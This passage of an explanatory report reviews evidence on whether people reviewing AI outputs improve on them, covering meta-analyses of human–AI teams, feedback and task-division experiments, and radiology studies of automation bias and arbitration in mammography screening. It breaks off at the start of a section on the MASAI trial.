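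Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This explanation fits both examples, but it is a hypothesis that the experiments they pooled weren't designed to test. In the hotel experiment, the experimenters told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, so the result doesn't seem to come from instructions that made people suspicious of it.

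Compared with people alone, the average effect of combining people and machines was +0.64, a medium to large gain. In the hotel example, this comparison is the rise from 55% to 69%. The average is probably somewhat too high, because statistical tests showed signs that studies were more likely to be published if they showed a gain over people alone. The tests showed no such signs for the comparison with whichever did better alone, people or machines.

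### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the negative average reflects how researchers ran the experiments. People get better at using advice if they find out when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues went back to all 74 papers and found that participants typically came for a single session, judged about 30 cases and never learned the right answers. Participants were told the right answers as they went along in only ten of the papers, which supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

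They then compared studies with and without such feedback, again measuring the combination against the better of the two:

| Comparisons | Number | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

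Feedback made an estimated difference of 0.34 overall (−0.01 to 0.69) and 0.60 when the AI also explained its answers (0 to 0.94). It made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback whether to believe them.

The reply is a fair criticism of the average. A result from people who judged 30 cases without ever learning the answers is weak evidence about someone who has spent years with the same software and learned where it goes wrong. But the reply doesn't establish that learning would make the person and machine together better than the better of the two alone. Both intervals for studies with feedback include zero, and the most favourable estimate rests on 24 comparisons from what appear to be four papers. No study in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others,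 so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen other characteristics one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same each time, which is reassuring but can't replace an experiment. They describe their results as correlational.

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), one of the four papers, allows a stricter test of the claim that explanations help whenever people get feedback. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge beer reviews and Amazon reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test. All of them got feedback, but only some saw explanations. The person and the AI together did better than either alone, with or without explanations, and explanations did not increase the gain.

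There is also a large later experiment with feedback. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had 1,501 Americans judge whether statements were true, with an AI's estimate in view. Participants did five practice statements and then 30 more, and they saw the right answer after each one. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Feedback may have helped them to draw level, but it didn't take them clearly past the AI. (The average could hide some improvement towards the end.)

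When the machine outperforms the person, feedback may do little more than raise their joint performance to that of the machine alone. Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data for three of the studies, and found that people learned to agree more with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals about it. This reduces the loss from adding a person, but a person who has learned to agree with the machine no longer corrects many of its errors, so the organisation might as well let the machine decide.

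Some reviewers also get little feedback outside the laboratory. A radiologist who wrongly clears a woman may find out years later, if at all, and a moderator who restores a post may never hear about it again. For reviewers like these, the experiments without feedback may be more realistic. Berger and colleagues' results are probably most useful as a reason to make feedback a regular part of the job.

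### Dividing the cases

In most of these experiments, the person and the machine both judged every case. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three that assigned each of them a separate part of the work in advance. In one, a program sorted images and passed some of them to people, using learning to defer, which the previous section describes. The combination was right 84% of the time, against 75% for the program and 67% for people. In another, physiotherapists corrected the information that an AI used to assess patients. Accuracy was 93%, against 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, lower than the 5.8 for people writing alone. The average effect across the three was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing the work helps.

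Agarwal and colleagues provide much better evidence. The statements in their experiment came from a database built on Wikipedia, and about 65% of them were true. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in July 2024, and it had no internet access. The researchers adjusted its estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% chance of being true were true. Participants could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each right answer along with a chance of a larger prize.

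The researchers estimated *V*(*x*), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability *x* that it is true. Someone who followed the AI would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, so the best rule is to let the AI decide whenever that number is higher than *V*(*x*). At *x* = 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% if they had followed the AI. At *x* = 81%, they were right 79% of the time, compared with 81% if they had followed it. When *x* was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had agreed with the AI.

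From these estimates, the researchers predicted the accuracy of different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---:|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |

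Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) then tested the predictions on new people in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*. They planned for 2,000 participants, each of whom would judge eight statements under each of five arrangements: those in the table that involve people, plus one in which the AI gave only a three-level signal. In every arrangement, measured accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. The two arrangements at the bottom of the table were statistically indistinguishable, so nearly all the benefit came from deciding who should judge which statement rather than from showing people the AI's opinion.

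Participants took 46.8 seconds per statement on average. Having them check every statement with the AI's probability in view raises accuracy by 0.2 percentage points over the AI alone, or one fewer error per 500 statements. That is about six and a half hours of work for each error removed, if so small a difference is real. The best rule would not have had people check statements that the AI rated as certainly true, and they already spent about 40% less time on these than on statements it rated as uncertain.

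People's main mistake was trusting themselves too much. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people gave about the right weight to the AI's probability but too much to their own evidence. However, some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the database. When the researchers checked 50 statements, they disagreed with three of the official answers and could not settle another three.

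### Writing the rules in advance

A moderator could also decide beforehand which of the machine's decisions to trust. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested this with 240 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Each searched through real comments and wrote at least ten keyword rules. Most participants wrote rules that report a comment if it contains a particular word and the classifier calls it toxic. A comparison group wrote ordinary keyword rules, which report every comment containing the word. Reddit's volunteer moderators already use such rules.

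Half the participants worked on Wikipedia comments, which were similar to the classifier's training data. Their rules combined with the classifier did better than either the classifier alone or ordinary keyword rules. The other half worked on Reddit comments, where the classifier was much less reliable. Combining their rules with the classifier improved on the classifier alone but didn't beat ordinary keyword rules. A person can narrow down where a weak classifier is trustworthy, but sometimes it is better not to use it at all. When the researchers tried a version of the classifier in a real Reddit community, the moderators asked them to turn it off because it raised so many false alarms.

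Lai and colleagues measured success mainly by precision, the share of reported comments that really were toxic. They did not count it as an error when a toxic comment fell outside every rule, arguing that busy volunteers can't deal with everything. That makes the result hard to compare with the others, since a system can often raise its precision simply by reporting fewer comments. The method's great advantage is that it saves people time. Once they have written the rules, no one needs to look at each comment before the system reports it.

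### Deciding first

If people stop thinking once they see the machine's answer, one remedy is to delay showing it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants liked the most effective designs least, which matters if reviewers can choose their own tools or click through a step they find annoying.

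Deciding first also takes at least as much time as an unaided decision on every case, so it removes most of the time that software might have saved. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the most it could improve accuracy in fact-checking by combining a person's independent judgement with the AI's probability, using the best possible weights. The result was about as accurate as letting the AI decide the cases it classified with high confidence and people decide the rest. At least for that task, a separate human opinion on every case would add little beyond this simpler division.

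### Explanations

The pooled experiments don't support many designers' hope that reviewers who can see the machine's reasons will notice when they are bad. People and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an average effect of −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without, and the gap between those figures is well within chance. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

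Explanations may work when they make checking easier than doing the task from scratch. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), with 731 people across five studies who had to find the way out of a maze while an AI suggested the exit. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Larger rewards for being right also reduced it. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and many explanations fail because reading them properly is as much work as solving the problem. Highlighting the words that led a classifier to label a joke hateful seems to be one such explanation, since the moderator still has to work out whether it is a joke.

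### Warnings

The easiest intervention is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments. Participants played doctors and classified pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common, which is easy to see. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 pictures. It was wrong on ten, all of the same type, with a 60/40 split between the colours. The error rates below are for those ten.

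In the first experiment, with 175 students, people who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of these pictures. People who had read that 80% were correct made errors on 20%, and people who had read neither statement made errors on 29%. Only the difference between the first group and the last was significant, and only in the second half of the task. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors from about 30% to 17%.

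The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group that worked without the AI. This time the warned group made errors on 32% of the pictures and the unwarned group on 35%, a difference that could easily be chance, although the warning had seemed to work before. The group without the AI made errors on 4%, so the warned group's error rate was still about eight times as high.

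Lack of awareness that the AI made mistakes doesn't explain this. Most participants in the third experiment said they had noticed mistakes, and those who were asked to estimate the AI's error rate put it at about 20% on average, close to the true 17%. But a reviewer who knows how often a machine is wrong may still not know which of its answers to reject.

The AI did help on pictures with the opposite 40/60 split, where its advice was right. People with the AI made errors on 3% to 5% of these pictures, compared with 13% for people without it. Vicente and Matute's figures imply error rates over all 60 pictures of about 3% for people alone, 17% for the AI alone and 6% to 7% for people with the AI. People therefore did worse with the AI even though they were far more accurate than it, whereas in the meta-analysis combinations tended to do well if the person was stronger. One reason may be that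 the AI's errors all fell on pictures close to the dividing line, where people were most willing to doubt their own judgment.

A warning takes seconds to read and didn't stop people from accepting correct advice in the first experiment, so there is little reason not to give one. The warning did seem to have some effect in the third. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had received its advice without a warning continued to make more errors on the same type of picture (24%) than people who had never received any (6%). The warned group's error rate was 15%, which was not significantly different from either.

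### What stronger machines change

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis are old by the standards of the field, and the last of them appeared in mid-2023. The machine was some form of deep learning in 198 of the 370 comparisons, a simple statistical model in 107 and a simulation in 65. If the pattern by relative strength holds, better machines should increase the number of tasks on which the machine alone outperforms the person alone. On those tasks, the two together improve more on the person's results but fall further short of the machine's.

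Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes the language models behind today's chatbots. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and did the calculations, with small checks by the researchers. By October 2026 they had pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone, by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 (0.52 to 0.18). Without outliers the loss was 0.20. The loss has persisted with better models, but the results are too similar to the earlier ones to show that it has grown.

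Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so more than 90% of them can't show whether adding a person improved on the AI's own performance. *AutoAnalysis* also accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models it covers were probably out of date by the time the results appeared. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone, but not with any reported gain over the better of the person and the AI. This could be simply because explanations persuade people to agree more often with an AI that is usually right.

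Individual experiments with language models show the same pattern. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with help from an AI. The AI alone was right 70% of the time, and people using its help were right 66% of the time.

In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how a stronger model would change their results. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and recalculated the best division of fact-checking between people and AI. The best rule still gave people a substantial share of the statements, though much smaller than before, but it was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They ran no new experiment, and assumed that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they had to the same probability from the old one. The participants were also members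 of the public with a search engine, and a reviewer with information that the model can't get might still improve on the AI's decisions.

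## Reader experiments in radiology

Most participants in the experiments above were new to their tasks. Radiologists have years of training, but they also accept incorrect advice from software and reject correct advice. Most of the evidence comes from reader experiments, in which radiologists interpret old images for which the researchers already know the answers. No patient's care depends on the result, so researchers can show incorrect advice on purpose.

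### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the first clear estimate of overreliance on AI in mammography. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. Categories 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. The category guides the woman's next steps but is not a diagnosis.

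The researchers chose a suggested category to show with each mammogram, but the radiologists believed that the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
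| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice, and Dratsch was surprised that wrong advice affected them too. The inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to following suggestions that were too high, which in a clinic would tend to cause needless biopsies.

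The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment can't show how they would have rated the same images alone. Correct advice may have improved their ratings, so wrong advice may not explain the whole gap between the two columns. A rating also counted as correct only if it matched the exact category, and two competent radiologists can differ by one category. That may be why all three groups departed from correct advice about a fifth of the time.

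The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions and wrongly changed 17.7% of the right ones, so by the break-even condition they would improve on any system that is wrong more than 28% of the time. For the inexperienced group, the break-even error rate is about 51%. The pretend system was wrong on 30% of the 40 test mammograms, so the most experienced radiologists barely improved on it and the least experienced made its results considerably worse.

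Bad advice from a person may do as much damage as bad advice from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites an experiment in which physicians saw the same incorrect advice attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Missing what the software missed

Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that real software makes. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real mistakes made by Lunit, a commercial product. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the software and, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. Cameras tracked their eyes both times.

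The software put a prompt on any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers chose the cases so that the software had missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. It was right about the remaining 32, of which 26 were cancers.

| Cases | Measure | Readers alone | Readers with software |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 14 cancers the software missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
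| 14 false alarms | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

When working alone, the typical reader caught most of the cancers that the software had missed, but the same reader caught well under half when shown the software's output. Seeing the machine's answer can therefore make a reviewer miss errors they would have caught alone, so their chance of catching its errors depends on more than whether the two would fail on the same cases when working separately.

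Oddly, the readers raised fewer false alarms with wrong prompts than with none. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the example of a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the software. Only two did so with the software, although it displayed three prompts. The prompts had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and perhaps such low scores reassured readers who would otherwise have recalled the woman.

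Sensitivity may have fallen and specificity risen simply because the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round. Everyone read without the software first, so the design can't rule this out. Going by the medians, the typical reader missed four or five more of the 14 cancers with the software and wrongly recalled two or three fewer of the 14 healthy women.

The eye-tracking results suggest a mechanism, but the changes were small. On the cancers that the software had missed, readers' eyes paused 0.44 times per second with the software and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, each pause shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues, as quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), interpret the lower rate of pauses as reduced search effort. It is hard to believe that a 6% drop in that rate could by itself nearly halve detection.

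Eye movements also changed only on cases where the software was wrong, which is puzzling because the readers didn't know which cases those were. Readers see no prompts whether the software has missed a cancer or there is none to find, so they should search less in both situations. The test set contained only six normal mammograms that the software had judged correctly, so the study could easily have missed a change on those.

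Taib and colleagues want vendors to set thresholds so that the software misses fewer cancers without adding prompts. A lower threshold produces more prompts, so these aims conflict unless the software improves. According to AuntMinnie, the median reading took 25 seconds with no prompts and 34 seconds with four or more.

A narrower search can also help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The software's output contained no planted errors. With the software, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they spent 5.4 seconds on the area of the cancer instead of 4.4.

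The radiologists' area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This measure of accuracy is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though either change could be due to chance. The two eye-tracking experiments are compatible because radiologists seem to look where the software points, which is useful when the cancer is there and harmful when it is somewhere else.

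### Heatmaps and deciding first

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first alone, then with software, and then with software and heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that contributed most to the software's output. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the software's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but still plausible.

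For half of the altered recommendations, the radiologists saw the advice before deciding, and they followed it in 65 of 180 decisions (36%). For the other half, they recorded their own opinion first, and in 61 of 180 decisions (34%) they then changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice. The two measures differ slightly, but deciding first appears to have protected these radiologists very little. It had worked better for people choosing ingredients in Buçinca's experiment.

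The Milan team still suggests that a safer workflow may need an unaided first reading, and Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls such a reading the cheapest protection available. The team's own results only weakly support that advice. A written first opinion also lets a hospital track how often the software changed a radiologist's mind and whether the change was for the better.

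With heatmaps, both rates fell by about half, to 18% and 17%. Explanations helped less in the general experiments above, but there are reasons to doubt this result. The heatmap round came last, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had practised with the software.

The altered advice may also have made heatmaps look more useful than they are. The researchers changed the category that the radiologists saw. If the heatmap still showed what the software had really detected, it could have contradicted the altered category, giving radiologists a clue that they would not get with a genuine error. Radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could also switch on a heatmap, and they followed wrong advice anyway. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

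### Overruling right advice

At the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied, the arbitrators were much more willing to reject the software's assessment. The researchers used the records of 50,000 women to compare the usual two human readers with an arrangement in which software replaced the second. Some women, such as those with implants, had records the software could not handle, which left 45,602. Working in pairs, 22 readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arrangements without knowing the outcomes.

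In the table, a woman counts as flagged "before" arbitration if either of the first two readers, human or software, flagged her. "After" is the arbitrators' final decision.

| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and software, before | Person and software, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity, cancers found at that screening (352) | 100.0% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
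| Sensitivity, cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity (44,879 healthy women) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The middle rows matter most for earlier diagnosis, because they cover cancers that the programme did not find at the original screening. Before arbitration, the person and the software together flagged 124 of these 371 later cancers, compared with 51 for two people. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21. Arbitration therefore reduced the potential gain from 73 earlier diagnoses to ten, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

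Arbitration was still necessary. Without it, the person and the software would have recalled 11.8% of healthy women, or about 5,300. The arbitrators reduced that to 3.2%, or about 1,440, but they also dismissed 117 women with cancer whom either the person or the software had flagged. They avoided 33 needless recalls for each cancer they missed. With two human readers, the ratio was about 42 to one.

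The final results met the study's main test, that using software should not lower sensitivity or specificity by more than five percentage points. Sensitivity was 1.2 points higher with the software (interval from 0.7 points lower to 3.2 points higher). That could satisfy a health service that mainly wants to save readers' time, but it would disappoint one that hoped to find cancers earlier.

### The 93 overruled cancers

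The software had recalled 93 of the women with cancer whom the arbitrators dismissed. Thirteen of their cancers were found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening. For 84 of the women, Warren and colleagues could compare the software's marks with the location of the cancer.

| What the software had marked | Women |
|---|---:|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
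| The cancer and other places | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Not the cancer | 36 |

In the last group, the software correctly flagged women who had cancer but marked the wrong place. Arbitrators who saw nothing suspicious in the marked area may have judged that area correctly. Further tests could still have found the cancer, but the mark would not have led anyone to it. The 24 women in the first row are the clearest cases of arbitrators wrongly overriding the software.

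The arbitrators also correctly overruled the software in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had recalled a healthy woman, or about 25 correct dismissals for each of the 93 cancers. Across both arrangements, 93% of the cases they arbitrated involved healthy women, so considerable scepticism was reasonable.

Earlier mammograms probably contributed to the wrongful overrides. Three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the software. The arbitrators knew that the software did not analyse earlier images. If a shadow looked the same as it had three years before, that seemed to be better evidence than the software's, but it may have misled the arbitrators about some of these women.

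Wrong marks may also have contributed, because an obviously wrong mark makes a correct one beside it less credible. The software made an average of 1.27 wrong marks on the mammograms of women whose cancers it had flagged but the arbitrators dismissed, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for healthy women. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the software's assessment in 87% of the dismissed cancers, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated with the software.

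In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five answers. Twelve complained that it marked too many calcifications (specks of calcium in the breast). Warren and colleagues suggest showing arbitrators a confidence value for each mark, removing more false marks and telling readers how past cases turned out. Another option is to recall women without arbitration when the software's confidence value is very high. That would prevent some wrongful overrides, but it would remove the check on mistakes with high confidence values.

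### Fewer readings, more arbitrations

Replacing the second reader with software halved the number of ordinary human readings, from 91,204 to 45,602. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283, because the software flagged more healthy women than the human second readers had.

Most of the increase in arbitrations came from the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, where they rose from 891 to 2,158. If both readers there flagged a woman, she was recalled without arbitration. The other centre arbitrated every flagged case, and its arbitrations rose from 2,558 to 3,125. Its human readers also flagged women more often than those at the first centre. The software performed about the same at both centres, so it added far more disagreements at the first than extra flagged cases at the second.

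Halving the number of readings saves less than half the time. Warren and colleagues estimate the saving at 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Applying that assumption to the counts above gives about a third. Both figures leave out the 8.7% of women whose mammograms the software could not process, who would still need two human readers. Difficult cases that two people have to discuss also make up a larger share of the remaining work.

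### Weighing a probability against one's own opinion

Two of the economists behind the fact-checking experiment have also studied how radiologists combine their own judgement with a machine's. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients and give the probability that each condition was present. Depending on the case, the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

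The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

The radiologists did not ignore the AI. Its probabilities reduced the gap between their estimates and its own by 18%. Agarwal and colleagues describe how they combined the two with a formula based on odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25:

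log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, both weights, *b* and *d*, should be 1. In the model that best fitted the data, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88.

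Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, and the AI's output is nine times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the odds should rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 69%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would reach only 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's output "automation neglect".

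The radiologists also made a second mistake. The best-fitting model implies that they treated the AI's evidence as entirely separate from their own, although both came from the same X-ray and they had already taken part of what the AI detected into account. In the extreme case, where the AI adds nothing to what the radiologist has seen, the right answer stays at 20% and any movement towards 34% is an error. Treating the evidence as separate can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correctly combining the two sources would have lowered them.

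Underweighting alone would make the AI less useful but not harmful, because radiologists would still adjust their assessment in the right direction, whereas double counting can make it harmful. In the experiment, the AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it gave an intermediate probability. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who had been confident that the condition was absent. The benefits and harms roughly cancelled out.

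Dratsch's radiologists followed bad advice, while Agarwal's gave advice too little weight. These findings are compatible because someone who gives every suggestion too little weight will still move toward the wrong answer when a suggestion is wrong. Radiologists may also respond differently to a single suggested category than to a probability. In both experiments, they had difficulty judging when to rely on the advice. Simply urging radiologists to trust software more, or less, would reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

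Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most patients should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output, and that few should go to a radiologist who does, unless training can correct the mistakes. This agrees with the fact-checking experiment. The case for dividing the work is weaker in radiology in one respect, because accuracy was judged against specialists' opinion rather than the patients' later health. The AI was also a research model published in 2019. A more accurate one would change which cases should go to whom, and might leave fewer for people.

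### Which radiologists benefit

If software helps some radiologists and harms others, a hospital might give it only to those it helps. In Agarwal's study, 48% of radiologists improved with the AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tried to identify them in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, which covered 140 radiologists from the same project and 15 chest X-ray tasks.

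Years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from the AI. Accuracy without the AI did not either, although many people expect weaker readers to gain most. Radiologists who were better without the AI were generally still better with it.

Yu and colleagues show how easily a study can overstate the benefit of AI to weaker radiologists. A radiologist who has an unlucky run of cases without the AI will probably do better on the next set, with or without it. If the AI is introduced in between, it will appear to have helped a weak reader. The researchers therefore measured each radiologist's unaided accuracy on one set of patients and the effect of the AI on another. When they used the same patients for both, they found a strong but spurious link between poor unaided performance and benefit from the AI.

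The accuracy of the AI's output mattered more. On a scale from 0 to 100, radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points when the AI was within 20 points of the specialists' answer. It rose by 16.8 points when the AI was more than 80 points off, though that happened in only 371 readings.

Several smaller experiments find that experience protects against wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised false alarms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30. For very experienced readers, the share was 19 in 30 both times.

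In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases. Misleading risk estimates reduced the share of correct management decisions among early-stage trainees from 77% to 45%. Among advanced trainees, the share hardly changed (91% to 89%).

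These results can be consistent with Yu's. The smaller experiments measured how far people follow wrong advice, while Yu's study measured the overall effect of advice that was mostly close to right. A beginner may lose more from bad suggestions but gain more from good ones, and end up with the same net benefit as an expert. Dratsch's very experienced readers were also quite susceptible to wrong advice, so seniority is a poor safeguard.

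The experiments produced conflicting results about which kind of mistake does more harm. In Taib's experiment, readers did worse when the software missed a cancer and better when it raised a false alarm. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists generally did worse when the AI's probability was too high than when it was too low by the same amount. The tasks and the readers' starting points differed. Taib's readers were recalling most of the healthy women in the false-alarm group before they saw any prompts, so they had little room to get worse. Yu and colleagues also caution that their comparison can't show which mental process causes the pattern.

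### Test sets and ordinary screening

Reader experiments isolate the effect of advice well. When the same radiologist reads the same mammogram with and without the software, differences between patients or radiologists can't explain a change in the result. Researchers can also plant errors, so that they choose which cases get bad advice instead of waiting for the software to fail on cases that may also be hard for people. These experiments give strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained readers.

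Reader experiments can't measure how many cancers readers miss in a clinic because the software missed them first. Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening, 70 have a cancer that a reader could find, and the software misses ten of those cancers. If a reader's sensitivity on those ten falls from 71% to 39%, as in Taib's experiment, the software causes about three additional missed cancers. If its prompts help the reader find three more of the other 60, the two effects cancel out. In Taib's experiment, the researchers chose the cases so that the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers, so the results can't show whether the software would prevent more missed cancers than it causes in practice. Measuring that requires a study of ordinary screening, such as MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden.

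Enriched test sets, which contain far more cancers than ordinary screening, can change how radiologists read. Half of the mammograms in the Milan and Gommers experiments showed cancer, whereas in London only 1.6% of the women had a cancer that was found within 39 months. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that a list with many cancers may shift a radiologist's threshold without the radiologist noticing. The prevalence effect suggests that people will flag more cases when targets are common, so the readers in these experiments may have had higher sensitivity and lower specificity than they do at work.

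Because the rate of wrong advice is high, radiologists may notice several bad suggestions in one sitting and become more suspicious than they would be at work, where months might pass between obvious mistakes. If so, the experiments understate overreliance. But volunteers may also check less carefully because they know that no patient will suffer, which would make the experiments overstate it. Sánchez treats Dratsch's and Taib's results as signals that need confirmation, partly for these reasons.

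Having too few readers is often a bigger problem than having too few images. The Milan experiment had only two radiologists at each level of experience. When they saw the advice first, the least experienced pair followed 25 of 60 altered recommendations and the most experienced pair followed 18 of 60, but with different radiologists the order might have been reversed.

The London study avoids several of these problems. It used an ordinary mix of women, the software's own mistakes and each centre's usual rules for arbitration. But the readers knew their decisions would not affect anyone, and only one of the 22 had used AI before. A year of working with the software might have reduced their distrust of it or given them more reasons for it.

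## Trials and programme data in breast screening

The best evidence on how software affects ordinary breast screening comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish study that was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Its results favour the software, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial tested a smaller role for radiologists rather than their removal.

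### How MASAI worked

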